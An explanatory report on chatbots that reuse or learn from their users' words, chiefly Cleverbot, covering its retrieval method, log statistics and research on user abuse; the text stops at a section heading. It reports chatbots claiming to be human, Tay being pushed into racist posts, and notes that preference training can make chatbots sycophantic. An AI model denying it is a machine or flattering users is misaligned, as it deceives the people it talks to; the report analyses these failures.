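# What chatbots that learned from their users showed about inheriting a crowd's values

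## Chatbots that answer with other people's words

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, usually by text. Several popular chatbots of the 2000s and 2010s stored sentences that people had typed, searched them for one that seemed to suit the moment, and sent it as a reply. Today's best-known chatbots instead compose their replies word by word. The website Cleverbot used the older method, as did the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda and, for its first three years, XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot launched in China that had 660 million users by 2018.

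Such a program has no views of its own, but its replies carry the tastes, prejudices and jokes of the people who wrote them. The older systems are worth studying because it is possible to trace how one person's words became a reply to another. A person typed a line, the program stored it, a filter let it pass, and a search retrieved it for a stranger. This is much harder to trace in a modern language model, where each writer's influence is spread across billions of numbers.

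### Rules, retrieval and generation

In the oldest kind of chatbot, a programmer writes the replies. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that scans each sentence for keywords, each with its own templates. One template looks for any words, then "you", then any words, then "me", so it splits "It seems that you hate me" into four parts. A matching rule takes the third part, "hate", and puts it into a stock reply, "What makes you think I hate you". The rule would work equally well with "love" or "bore", because the program doesn't use the word's meaning. If ELIZA finds no keyword, it makes an empty remark or returns to something the user mentioned earlier. Weizenbaum gave it the role of a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask to hear about boats without seeming ignorant of them.

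ALICE, which Richard Wallace began in 1995, followed the same plan on a larger scale. In *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E*, Wallace counts roughly 41,000 pairs of a pattern and a reply, against about 200 in the original ELIZA, and credits more than 500 volunteers with helping to develop the program. The public had some influence through the messages they sent. The program recorded those that matched no pattern completely, and a human supervisor, the "botmaster", wrote answers to them, starting with the most common. Wallace had considered a machine that would learn from its users without supervision, but he rejected the idea because he thought people were "simply too untrustworthy" as teachers, and many of them tried to sabotage the bot with false information.

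A retrieval-based chatbot takes the risk that Wallace declined. It replies by finding and reusing a stored human sentence. These sentences usually come from a conversation log, the record of what users and the bot said to each other. The program divides the log into query–response pairs, each consisting of a line and the line that followed it. When a new message arrives, the program looks for stored lines that resemble it and collects the responses that followed them. A component called the ranker scores these candidates and chooses which one to send. Makers seldom let the program search the whole log. They filter it first, and the part that remains is called the active database.

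A retrieval-based chatbot replies with sentences that people wrote, though neural networks can play a large part in choosing them. In XiaoIce, they helped to judge whether a stored reply suited the conversation. Because a person wrote each reply, the chatbot tends to sound like one. At one Turing test competition, 59 percent of the people who chatted with Cleverbot took it for a human being, according to Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human*. Cleverbot does not possess intelligence but borrows it, according to *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016) by Existor, the company behind the program.

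The third method uses a neural network to generate replies. The network learns from a large body of conversation to predict the next word from the words so far. It repeats this prediction to produce a whole sentence, possibly one that nobody has ever typed. It can always produce something, even on a subject its users never discussed, where a retrieval system has little to offer.

In the 2010s, the replies that neural networks generated were often poor. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared retrieved and generated replies on several thousand dialogues, using the same ranker to choose the replies in each case. Three human judges gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points, where 0 meant that it would probably end the conversation. Retrieval alone averaged 0.87 and the neural generator alone averaged 0.40, with two thirds of the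 generator's replies scoring 0. A hybrid that drew candidates from both averaged 1.09. The gap between retrieval and generation explains why the company kept sending users sentences that other people had written, even though it could generate new ones. The generator was a small network by present standards, so the gap is not evidence about current models.

### The main systems, 1996 to 2022

| Online from | Chatbot | Maker | Retrieval-based? |
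|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 or 1997 | Jabberwacky (Cleverbot from 2006) | Rollo Carpenter, later Existor | Yes |
| 2002 | SimSimi | ISMaker | Yes, but users write many replies as lessons |
| May 2014 | XiaoIce | Microsoft | Yes until August 2017, then a hybrid |
| March 2016 | Tay | Microsoft | Unknown |
| December 2020 | Lee Luda | Scatter Lab | Yes; version 2.0 (2022) is generative |
| August 2022 | BlenderBot 3 | Meta | No |

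Cleverbot answers entirely with other people's words. Its inventor, Rollo Carpenter, had the idea in 1982, and according to Existor the program went online as Jabberwacky in 1996, though Live Science gives 1997. A blog post titled *Jabberwacky* quotes the early website as saying that the program "stores everything everyone has ever said" and speaks only from that material. The website also said that the program, unlike ELIZA and similar chatbots, had no hard-coded rules. Cleverbot did not compose its answers, so it needed no rules for that, but by 2015 Existor was applying many rules to filter the log it drew on.

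The first Lee Luda also answered with other people's sentences, but these came from people who had been writing to friends and partners and had never talked to Luda. South Korea's privacy regulator found that the bot selected its lines from about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written on the messaging service KakaoTalk, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Luda's developer, Scatter Lab, got the messages through two of its other apps, which analysed people's chats for them.

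Daum's *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster* quotes Scatter Lab describing an algorithm that "finds the best responses depending on the context". Yoon's slides on the project, *이루다 Overview* (2023), list the first Luda as retrieval-based and its successor as generation-based. The company switched to a generative model to stop the bot from uttering sentences that people had written, according to Asia Business Daily's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*.

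SimSimi is a retrieval-based chatbot. The Next Web's *This obscure Korean bot has quietly turned into a swearing machine* (2016) explains that users entered new sentences by hand and that the bot did not learn automatically from conversation. According to *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses* (Chin, Baek and colleagues, 2025), when SimSimi has no answer, it asks the user for one and adds the pair to a shared database, which now holds more than 115 million pairs. The Next Web reports that the program picks a response at random, while the research article *User-Chatbot Conversations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a choice by similarity of text and context. In either case, a person wrote the reply. But people who teach SimSimi a reply are writing words for a machine to say to strangers, and they may approach that differently from chatting.

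According to Zhou and colleagues, XiaoIce used retrieval-based models from its launch in May 2014 and added neural generation in its fifth version, in August 2017. Retrieval still dominated after that, and they reported in 2018 that 70 percent of the bot's responses came from its own past conversations. Shum, He and Li (2018), in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, divide chatbots into rule-based systems such as ELIZA and ALICE and learning-based ones such as XiaoIce. That division misses the difference that matters here, since a program can learn from people by storing their sentences or by adjusting a network to predict them.

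Tay is the famous case and the hardest to classify. Microsoft released it on Twitter and two messaging services in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had drawn racist posts from it. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*, noted on launch day that the company had not said which techniques it used. Microsoft disclosed only that it had mined "relevant public data" and combined AI with material from a staff that included improvisational comedians. It never published the design in detail, so any precise explanation of how Tay turned its users' messages into its own is a guess.

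BlenderBot 3, a large generative model from Facebook's owner Meta, could search the web for information but wrote its own sentences. Meta released it to the public partly to study how a chatbot can improve from user feedback, such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a correction. Users therefore supplied judgments of the bot's sentences as well as sentences of their own.

### Opinions, manners and claims about oneself

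In this report, a crowd's values are the opinions, manners and self-descriptions that a chatbot picks up from its users, whether or not it can be said to believe them. Its stored sentences can include both sides of every argument, but observers can see which side it expresses, how often, and in reply to whom.

Opinions are the most obvious thing these chatbots inherit from their users. When Live Science asked Cleverbot how it gets smarter, it answered that one can become more knowledgeable but not more intelligent. This is a defensible position on a disputed question, and presumably an earlier user had typed it. Another user may well have typed the opposite, in which case Cleverbot could have given that answer to the next person who asked.

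A chatbot that replies with its users' words can copy their manners, whether rude or kind. Existor remarks that some people swear at Cleverbot and others try to flirt with it. Once such a line is in the log, Cleverbot can reuse it as a reply to whatever came before it, so if a user once answered a greeting with an insult, Cleverbot can answer the same greeting with that insult. It can reuse kind replies in the same way. Chin and colleagues examined how another chatbot, SimSimi, answered English-language messages about low mood between 2016 and 2021, and classed 902 of 3,108 replies, or 29 percent, as empathetic. Users probably wrote much of that sympathy, as they did much of the swearing for which SimSimi became known.

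Claims about oneself are different because they can become false when the speaker changes. "I'm 18" may be true when a student types it but is false when a program repeats it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a simple neural generator that, asked its age in two slightly different ways, answered 16 and then 18, because it had learned from people of many ages. XiaoIce always answered 18 because its makers had given it a persona, a fixed character with an age, a sex and tastes, which overrode what it had learned from the crowd on such points.

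In 2015, Existor trained a small recurrent neural network (RNN) on 7.5 million rows of Cleverbot conversation. When a tester told the program that it was not real, it replied that it was. Told that it was an RNN, it answered "no i'm not"; the reply it ranked second was "my name is cleverbot". Existor offers no explanation. One possible explanation is that people deny being machines when a chatbot accuses them of it, and the log was full of their denials. The program composed its answer word by word, but it still described itself as a person would. Generating replies does not by itself stop a chatbot from inheriting what its users say, because predicting what people would say is a form of imitation, as is looking up what they said.

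A remedy for one of these kinds of inheritance can miss the others. A list of forbidden words, which was a large part of Existor's filtering, will catch a good deal of abuse, but not a bigoted opinion in polite language or the claim "I am a real person", which contains no word to forbid.

### From sentences to ratings

Large language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots, also begin as imitators, by learning to predict the next word in an enormous body of mostly human text. Their makers then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People read two replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. The makers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores a reply to a given message. They usually assume that a rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores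 mean even odds, and a one-point lead means that raters choose A about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people actually made. The chatbot then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the chatbot more likely to produce the kind that scores high, generally with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The raters are often paid workers, but thumbs up and thumbs down from ordinary users can be used in the same process.

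Rating replies changes what a person contributes. A user who swore at Cleverbot added swearing to its log, whereas a user who presses thumbs down when a chatbot swears helps train it to stop. But people may prefer a reply that flatters them to one that corrects them, so a system that learns from their preferences can become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

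The steps that turn a crowd's sentences or ratings into a single reply give some people more weight than others. Someone who chats for hours leaves more lines in a log than someone who tries the bot once. Scatter Lab's apps also processed men's messages, but according to the regulator, Luda picked its sentences from a pool of women's messages only. A reward model that pools the choices of people who disagree will tend to reflect the preferences of the larger group, or of those who rate most often.

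## How Cleverbot turned users' messages into replies

Cleverbot got its replies from its users, through a process Existor described in January 2016. Each time a user typed a line, the program stored it as a good reply to whatever came before. It then found the conversation in its database that most closely matched the current one so far, and sent the line that had come next.

Carpenter's first version started with no data. As he recalled on Radiolab's *Talking to Machines* (2011), it repeated the first thing anyone said to it. It chose its second reply from the first two things it had heard, its third from the first three, and so on. From 1988 to 1997 only Carpenter and a few friends talked to it, and it learned slowly. After he put it online, it gathered about five million lines in ten years.

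### The loop, one line at a time

Existor's example begins with an empty database. A user types "hello", and because nothing came before it, the program stores it as a way to open a conversation. "Hello" is the only line in the database, so the program sends it back. The user then types "how are you?", which the program stores as something to say after "hello". The program compares the whole conversation (hello, hello, how are you?) with its data, which now has two lines to choose from, and sends "how are you?".

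That is a poor answer, but the database doesn't yet contain a better one because nobody has answered the question. The program gets an answer by asking the user. Existor's example stops there, but suppose the user now types "fine, thanks". The program stores this as a possible reply to "how are you?" and may give it to the next person who asks.

Cleverbot could not fully handle the Greek alphabet until late 2014. By October 2015 it had nearly 40,000 rows of Greek in its active database, virtually all learned from people typing to it.

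The rule can be put as a formula. Each row i of the active database has two parts: a context c_i, meaning the lines that led up to some moment in an old conversation, and a response r_i, the line that a user typed next. If c is the conversation now in progress, the program sends

r_k, where k = argmax_i s(c, c_i).

The function s scores how similar two contexts are, and "argmax" picks the row with the highest score. The program therefore sends the response whose stored context is most like the current one.

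Existor describes the rule only in prose and did not publish the scoring function s, which is the difficult part. It says the algorithm compares whole lines as strings of characters, millions of times for each reply, and does not search for keywords. It doesn't say how much more a recent line counts than an old one, or how the algorithm chooses when many rows score equally well.

The comparison has to be approximate because people seldom repeat themselves exactly. Existor examined 50 million lines from the active database and found about 24 million different ones, of which only 6 million occurred more than once. A program that required an exact match would often have had nothing to send, even if it compared only single lines rather than whole conversations.

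The formula does not depend on whether a response is true, kind, or widely held. Popularity matters only indirectly. Carpenter, quoted in Live Science, guessed that tens of thousands of people had answered "how are you?" and said that the program used the rest of the conversation to choose among their answers. If 1,000 of those answers fit equally well, 900 of them are friendly, and the program picks one at random, its reply will be friendly nine times in ten. Users' habits therefore determine how likely a friendly reply is. But if only one person has ever raised a subject, the program will always use that person's line.

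A contributor to Science Forums' *"Cleverbot" and the Turing Test* tested whether Cleverbot would reuse a user's message as a reply. Asked for "the distance from Timbuktu", Cleverbot replied with nonsense about the distance from the earth to the sun. The contributor responded, "How many pounds of flax?", and one exchange later typed Cleverbot's nonsense back to it. Cleverbot replied, "How many pounds of flax?", apparently because no one else had ever responded to that line. The contributor called Cleverbot easily "teachable", but found it harder to link three such statements in a loop, which worked only a few times.

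When no stored context closely matches the current conversation, Cleverbot still sends the reply that followed the closest one. On Radiolab, a producer told Cleverbot that an asteroid had hit his house that morning, and it answered, "I woke up at 1:00 pm this afternoon." Presumably a user had once typed that in reply to a remark about the morning.

Cleverbot also copies people's mistakes. When a user quoted in MetaFilter's *If it takes one to know one, where does that leave us?* (2010) typed lines from Queen's "Bohemian Rhapsody", Cleverbot continued the song with "Scaraboosh" instead of "Scaramouche", and then "Galileo figar". It could do this because earlier users had typed the words, evidently from memory.

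By 2016, most of what people had typed to Cleverbot could not come back as a reply. Existor estimated that the program had taken part in 7 or 8 billion interactions since 1996, each consisting of one line from the bot and the user's answer. The company had kept about 1.4 billion of these, and the program drew its replies from 279 million, or 3 to 4 percent of everything it had learned. (A table for December 2015 puts the active database at 320 million.) Limited storage and computing power kept the number down, as did Existor's filters.

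### Why Cleverbot said it was human

Each response in the database is something a person said to a bot, and Cleverbot later says it to a person in the same words. As a result, an "I" that referred to a human when the user typed it refers to a program when Cleverbot sends it, and "you" refers to a human instead of a program.

When users ask Cleverbot "Are you human?", the program stores the question and eventually asks someone else the same thing. That person replies with something like "Of course I am, you're the bot", which the program also stores. When another user asks "Are you human?", the question closely matches the stored context, so Cleverbot uses the stored reply, claiming to be human and calling the user the bot.

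The same contributor to Science Forums worked this out after Cleverbot claimed to be human and denied that the contributor was. Asked why, it replied, "I don't think you're human because it says that you're a bot." An earlier user had probably typed that to Cleverbot while looking at its website, which described it as a bot. That user was right and had given a good reason, but the sentence was false when Cleverbot sent it to the contributor.

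Better matching would not have stopped Cleverbot from claiming to be human. Existor imagines a Cleverbot with an infinitely large database and infinitely fast search, and concludes that it could respond exactly as a human would in any conversation. If asked whether it was human, it would say yes, as a human would. A log of what people say to a bot contains very few sincere statements like "I am a program". It may contain some from users who were joking or playing a part, and Cleverbot could tell the truth by accident if it repeated one of these.

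Cleverbot's makers warn in their App Store description that it says many things, including "claiming to be human," and assure buyers, "You will never talk to a human." But Carpenter told Radiolab that he received several emails a day from people convinced that the site was secretly connecting them to other people. He saw some truth in this. When the presenters asked who was really speaking in one of Cleverbot's replies, he said it was one human being who had said it at some point in the past.

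### A different speaker at every turn

Consecutive replies from Cleverbot could come from different people. The formula matches contexts, and a context need not reveal the age, sex or politics of the person who typed the response. Two replies in a row can therefore both suit the conversation but describe different people.

Existor noticed this property of the log while working on something else. It used a standard language-analysis program to group lines that appear in similar contexts. Among the very short lines, one group held numbers such as 18, 21 and 20, and another held first names such as Bob, Paul, Lisa and Jenny. People had given these in answer to the same few questions, so one age or name fits the surrounding conversation as well as another.

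*I Chat, Therefore I Am* shows this effect in a conversation Thompson arranged between ALICE and Cleverbot, then called Jabberwacky. Asked who had created it, Jabberwacky replied that its mother had given birth to it. Later it denied being an artificial intelligence and said it was a "natural pure genius", a name its mother had wanted to give it. When ALICE asked to hear more about the mother, Jabberwacky replied, "I don't have a mother. I am a computer", and some lines later it gave its age as 53. Thompson explains that both programs responded only to the last sentence they had received, so neither checked new claims against earlier ones. Matching the whole conversation, as Cleverbot did later, should have reduced these contradictions, but Existor admitted in 2016 that Cleverbot still forgot names and preferences.

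Cleverbot's stated opinions shifted in the same way. Another Science Forums user asked it whether it was a Republican. It first returned the question and then asked what the user would like to know. When the user repeated the question, it said, "Ok fine I'm a republican." Most likely, a past user had typed that reply after tiring of the same question from Cleverbot. A user who pressed it about a different party could have matched a different row and got a different answer. Neither reply would show that Cleverbot's users leaned one way.

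Cleverbot matches the user's lines as well as its own, so the user partly determines whose words come back. Someone who flirts with Cleverbot gets replies that people gave in earlier flirtatious conversations. Carpenter said on Radiolab that Cleverbot "is everything to everyone" and becomes somewhat like the person it is talking to. Each user therefore hears from people who were once in a similar conversation, who may be a small and unusual part of the crowd, rather than hearing the crowd's average view.

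Brian Christian, in a passage that Delight Springs' *The Most Human Human* (2025) reproduces, argues that to be human is to be a specific person with a life history and a point of view, and that people and machines become hardest to tell apart when "a puree is made of that identity". Corti and Gillespie tested how such a mixture comes across when a person speaks it. In their experiments, which *The Body That Speaks* describes, a person repeated a chatbot's lines aloud, usually Cleverbot's, to someone who did not know where the words came from. Over ten minutes of conversation, the listeners did not realize that a machine was supplying them. But the sentences, while human enough individually, did not add up to one ordinary person, and the listeners tended to think that the speaker had a personality disorder, such as social anxiety, or was acting.

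### Two Cleverbots in conversation

In 2011 at Cornell University, Hod Lipson, who taught a class on artificial intelligence, asked two doctoral students, Igor Labutov and Jason Yosinski, to have two chatbots talk to each other. According to *Chatty robots go viral on YouTube* (Steele, 2011), they connected two laptops to Cleverbot, started the conversation with "Hi", and gave each side a computer-generated face and voice. A video of the exchange had more than a million views by the end of August.

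The two copies exchanged pleasantries and then began to quarrel. In the transcript in Techdirt's *Pure Awesomeness* (2011), one tells the other that it is a robot. The other says no, its name is Cleverbot. The first insists that it is a robot and that its name is Cleverbot, and the second concedes, "I am a robot." Gizmodo's *Two Chatbots Face Off to Discuss God, Unicorns* quotes the later lines "Together, we are robots" and then "I'm not a robot, I'm a unicorn." Steele attributes the unicorn line to some human who had apparently once said it.

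Labutov and Yosinski gave a similar explanation for the quarrel in The Technium's *Theological Chatbots*. People often accuse chatbots of lying and ask them where they came from, so two Cleverbots talking to each other repeat those accusations and questions. Each copy addressed the other as a person addresses a machine.

The students had tried the same thing with ELIZA, which soon began repeating itself. Cleverbot had far more material to draw on, but the students said a longer run was less varied and less strange than the famous video, which shows the first conversation they recorded. The video illustrates the exchange of roles well, but it can't show how often Cleverbot accused people of being robots.

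Existor later had rules to stop Cleverbot from talking to itself or learning from other bots. Without them, the program would store a bot's lines as if a person had typed them, and its own claims to be human would be added to the log as more examples of what humans say.

### How human it seemed

Cleverbot's best-known result comes from the Techniche festival in Guwahati, India, on 3 September 2011. Thirty volunteers each held a typed four-minute conversation with an unknown partner, according to IOL's *A computer that's as clever as a human*. Half talked to Cleverbot and half to a human, while an audience watched on large screens. From 1,334 votes, Cleverbot scored 59.3 percent and the humans 63.3 percent.

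IOL and Live Science probably misread Cleverbot's 59.3 percent score as the share of voters who thought it was human. Guinness World Records' *Highest score in a live Turing test* explains that judges rated how human each conversation seemed on a scale from 0 to 10, with anything above 5 counting as a pass. The score would then be an average rating of about 5.9, compared with about 6.3 for the human participants. Judges who were unsure and gave everyone a 6 would have produced much the same result.

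The number of votes also makes the test look larger than it was, because many people judged the same few conversations. About 15 of these were with Cleverbot if half the volunteers talked to it, though Guinness puts the number at thirty. The Kurzweil Library's *Software tricks people into thinking it is human* (2011) reports that Huma Shah, who organised Turing tests in Britain, asked whether the participants had ever encountered a chatbot before. The format also made the test fairly easy for the machine. Each volunteer had only one partner, whereas in Turing's other arrangement a judge questions a human and a machine in parallel and has to say which is which. Shah, Warwick and colleagues ran both kinds of test at Bletchley Park in 2012 and found the parallel test stronger (*Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, 2014).

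The public also used a slightly different version of the program. According to Live Science, the competition version searched the database 42 times for each reply, while the online version searched it only three times. Existor mentions another test in which Cleverbot scored 42 percent.

Some of the program's earlier prizes depended less on what it had learned from the crowd. *Can Machines Talk?* (Shah, Warwick and colleagues, 2016) records that the program, under the name Jabberwacky, won the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, in 2005 and 2006. The 2006 winner was a character called Joan, whose author said she had given Joan 16,000 lines of conversation over the year, according to a post on Science Forums. The same post quotes Carpenter on scripting tools that he combined with the learned material where he wanted control over a conversation. Existor's account of the public Cleverbot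 mentions no such scripts, but a contest entry with thousands of lines by one writer is weak evidence of what a chatbot can learn from a crowd alone.

The Techniche result still shows that in four-minute conversations, sentences people had written for other occasions seemed nearly as human as sentences people were writing on the spot. According to Physics Today's *Software passes Turing test* (2011), Carpenter said that passing such a test shows an ability to imitate intelligence but does not prove that intelligence is present.

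### The same denial from a neural network

The small neural network that Existor trained on Cleverbot's log in 2015 had an off-the-shelf design, with a single hidden layer of 256 units and a vocabulary of about 200,000 words. Existor fed it each conversation as one long sequence, with markers for the start of the conversation and the end of each line. The network composed its replies instead of looking them up, so the retrieval formula did not apply to it.

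The role swap still occurred. Existor published the network's four highest-scoring replies to the statement that it was an RNN, each with a number for its probability. If the numbers are natural logarithms, as is usual, the probabilities are as follows.

| Candidate reply | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "no i'm not" | −2.13 | 12% |
| "my name is cleverbot" | −3.14 | 4% |
| "i don't think so" | −3.74 | 2% |
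| "you are very clever" | −4.36 | 1% |

Two of the four are plain denials. The last is a compliment that makes most sense coming from a user to Cleverbot, but here the network was ready to send it to a user. Probably few people in the log had ever accused anyone of being an RNN, so the network seems to have handled this accusation like the more common one of being a robot and produced the usual answer.

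Existor considered only the users' side of the log to be nearly 100 percent reliable as human conversation, and called Cleverbot's side "a mirroring" of what other users had said. But it ran most of its experiments on both sides, because that was easier and doubled the amount of data. A network trained on both sides would learn from people who denied being robots, and again from Cleverbot when it repeated their denials to other people.

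Existor published only two short conversations with the network and described the work as being at an early stage, so nobody can tell from them how often it claimed to be a person. Its training gives good reason to expect that it would. The network learned to assign a higher probability to whatever came next in the log, and the reply to "you are a robot" was often a denial. A larger network trained on more of the same data would have learned to give this wrong answer with higher probability.

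## Who filled the logs, and how people talk to a machine

Cleverbot's replies depended on who its users were and how much each of them wrote. A conversation log has a row for every message, so someone who typed a thousand lines appears in it a thousand times, whereas an opinion poll would count them once.

Existor measured its visitors with Google Analytics. In September 2015, more than 60 percent of the users measured were aged 18 to 24, and 55 percent were female. Google Analytics did not measure under-18s, who Existor suspected were a significant part of the audience, so the crowd was probably even younger than these figures suggest. Use by language was also out of proportion to the number of speakers worldwide. English and Spanish each accounted for about 29 percent of use, and Hungarian for 3.9 percent, nearly twice as much as French, although French has many times more speakers.

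These figures describe visitors. Existor did not publish how much each group typed, so women may have written more or less than 55 percent of the lines. The filters also changed the mix, because Existor's lists of banned strings were more complete in English than in most other languages. An insult in Hungarian probably had a better chance of reaching the active database than the same insult in English.

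### A few long conversations

In the year before January 2016, Existor's websites had 69.1 million sessions and 2.04 billion interactions, or about 30 interactions per session. But 2.8 million conversations reached their 100th interaction, 475,000 their 200th and 67,000 their 400th.

By these counts, the 2.8 million long conversations contributed at least 341 million interactions. Each had at least 100, for a total of 280 million. The 475,000 that reached 200 added at least another 100 each, or 47.5 million, and the 67,000 that reached 400 added at least another 200 each, or 13.4 million. About 4 percent of sessions therefore supplied at least 17 percent of all interactions. The true share must be higher, because this sum counts a conversation of 199 interactions as only 100.

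The result is rough because Existor counted page views as interactions, and a session is one visit to the site, which could include more than one conversation. The 69.1 million sessions came from only 41.8 million visitors. If the people who talked longest also came back most often, the log was more concentrated among visitors than among sessions.

Existor's figures for its stored data also point to concentration. In the unfiltered log, the average conversation had 45 interactions but the median was about 23, so the shorter half of the conversations can have supplied at most 26 percent of its interactions. In the active database, the average was 33 and the median again about 23, which raises the limit to 35 percent.

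A single user could type far more than the average. *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities* (De Angeli and Carpenter, 2005) mentions someone who chatted with Jabberwacky for seven hours without a break and typed just under 1,000 entries. Users in the paper's sample of conversations typed 41 on average, so this person typed about as many entries as 24 average users.

WildChat, a recent public collection of chats with OpenAI's GPT models, is lopsided too. Researchers gathered it by offering free access to people who agreed to share what they typed. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), it covers more than 2.6 million users, nearly 95 percent of whom had a single conversation. Only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They are 0.03 percent of users, but at 100 or more conversations each, they account for at least 1.8 percent of the 4.7 million conversations.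 WildChat may exaggerate the imbalance, since it was free and had looser limits on use than an ordinary account, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that power users are unusually dominant in it. The number of users is also uncertain. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) warns that WildChat identifies people by a scrambled form of their internet address, which is much less reliable than an account login.

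### How 2 percent of users can supply 91 percent of the replies

A few users can write a much larger share of the lines on a single subject than of the log as a whole. Suppose that a chatbot has 1,000 users, and that 980 of them seldom think about a certain religious minority and write only 49 lines about it in total. The other 20 are hostile to the minority and write 25 lines each, or 500 in total. Those 20 people are 2 percent of the users, but they wrote 91 percent of the 549 lines on the subject.

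In general, if a fraction p of users is hostile and leaves a lines each on a subject, while everyone else leaves b lines each on average, the hostile share of the available replies is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

In the example, p is 0.02, a is 25 and b is 0.05. The formula does not include the number of users, so collecting data from a million users with the same habits would not fix the problem.

Someone who inspected the log might not notice the 500 hostile lines. If the 980 ordinary users typed 40 lines each on all subjects, the hostile lines would be little more than 1 percent of the total, and a random sample of 100 lines would contain about one of them. But a user who asked the chatbot about the minority would get answers drawn from the 549 lines.

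The hostile users have outsized influence because they write more and are far more likely to mention the minority. If the program kept only one line per user on each subject, and the 49 ordinary lines came from 49 people, the hostile users' share of the lines about the minority would fall from 91 percent to 29 percent. That is still about fifteen times their share of the users, because most other users never mentioned the minority.

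These percentages cover the replies the program could send, and the matching process decides which ones it does send. A polite question might match a polite line, but with 500 hostile lines to search and only 49 others, the closest match will often be hostile.

The 20 users need not know one another or intend to teach the chatbot anything. Safebot, a chatbot that people taught by giving it replies, is a small real case. In the trial that *A Safe Collaborative Chatbot for Smart Home Assistants* describes, participants repeatedly marked two users' replies as offensive. Under its rules, Safebot then removed everything those two had taught it.

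### Abuse in Jabberwacky's log

Even a log in which everyone counted equally would record how people talk to a chatbot, which differs from how they talk to each other. De Angeli and Carpenter studied Jabberwacky's log for 22 November 2004. They selected 146 conversations, including all 103 in which the user had typed more than 20 lines, and set aside ten that were mainly in languages other than English. Of the remaining 136, 14 were mainly about hard-core sex, which is about 10 percent, though De Angeli and Carpenter give 11. Jabberwacky's makers had designed it to know nothing about the topic, but these users kept going for an average of ten turns.

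The researchers also counted word stems, treating different forms of a word as one. They kept the 147 stems that occurred at least ten times and could be nouns, verbs or adjectives. About 10 percent of the stems were abusive, which shows little about how often people used them. *Rude awakening for art of artificial intelligence* (Tysome, 2006) reported the figure as 10 percent of the words used, which would probably mean much more abuse. The most common swear word occurred 70 times, compared with 86 for "love" and 68 for "good".

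The sample covers one day and includes every long conversation but only some of the short ones, so we can't use it to estimate what share of visitors were abusive. It may better represent what Jabberwacky had to learn from, since long conversations make up most of a log.

De Angeli and Brahnam (2008), in *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, give the same two figures, 10 percent of stems and about 11 percent of the sample, presumably from the same conversations. They also found that users persistently tried to establish which speaker was human and which was a machine, and tested what the chatbot could understand. Two people chatting online would rarely need to discuss these subjects. De Angeli and Brahnam concluded that people treat a talking computer more like something "not quite an object yet not quite human" than like a person. This counts against the Media Equation, a theory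 that people respond to computers as they do to other people.

Some of the abuse was a reaction to how Jabberwacky worked. Users called it a liar 22 times, usually because it had contradicted itself, as a chatbot with many authors tends to. Users who called it stupid were mostly stressing that it was a machine.

One user told Jabberwacky, "you are my slave", and ordered it to give its name. De Angeli and Carpenter suggest that people see themselves as the master in these conversations, and that abuse is therefore normal there and doesn't imply that the users are antisocial elsewhere. This is a hypothesis, and a few transcripts cannot settle it. Anonymity probably matters too, since the researchers had found less abuse, and milder abuse, in an earlier study where participants had to hand in their logs. But De Angeli told Tysome that some people spoke to the chatbot with respect and compassion,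 as if to a new friend.

### The same people, talking to people

To tell whether people are more abusive because they are talking to a machine, we have to compare chatbot logs with conversations between people. Hill, Ford and Farreras (2015), in *A comparison between human–human online conversations and human–chatbot conversations*, compared 100 instant-messaging conversations between people with 100 conversations with Cleverbot. People sent Cleverbot shorter messages, with a less varied vocabulary and more swearing, but kept talking to it for longer.

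Hewitt and Beaver (2020), in *A Case Study of User Communication Styles with Customer Service Agents*, point out that the study's two sets of conversations came from unrelated settings. This weakens the comparison because people who message a friend and people who visit a website to amuse themselves with a robot may differ in many ways besides whom they are talking to. Hewitt and Beaver instead used customer service conversations from one financial company, 16,794 with human staff and 27,674 that began with a virtual agent.

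Customers again wrote less to the machine, about 9 words per turn compared with 14 to a person. They thanked it a quarter as often and said "you" to it less than half as often. But they hardly swore at all, and what little profanity there was went to human staff. Hewitt and Beaver put this down to the professional setting. Their comparison isn't perfect either, since the human conversations date from 2017 and the others from 2020, and the virtual agent may have received the easier problems. Still, their results make it doubtful that talking to a machine is enough to make people swear. In *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents*, De Angeli (2009) had concluded from several studies that abuse was common whatever the setting, but the results from this bank-like service contradict that.

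People are still less polite to chatbots than to other people, even since the arrival of large language models. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, used a language model to rate customers' messages on a scale from 1 to 5, and found that messages to human agents scored 14.5 percent higher for politeness and 5.3 percent higher for grammar than messages to a chatbot. The two groups of messages did not differ significantly in how much information or emotion they conveyed. A chatbot that learned from the messages sent to chatbots would learn to be less polite than customers are to human agents.

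Abuse of chatbots also differs in kind from abuse elsewhere. In *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) had gender-studies students label 6,837 examples from conversations with three systems. The system was the target of 92 percent of the abuse, whereas in one Twitter collection less than half was aimed at the person being addressed. The most common types were sexual harassment, with about 40 percent of the labels for type of abuse, sexism, with 19 percent, and attacks on the system's intelligence, with 12 percent. Racism was rare and mostly concerned third parties. Cercas Curry and colleagues found many of the examples by searching for offensive words, so the collection cannot show how common abuse is. But it suggests that a chatbot's log is a poor sample of the prejudices people express to one another.

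### What a chatbot does with sexual harassment

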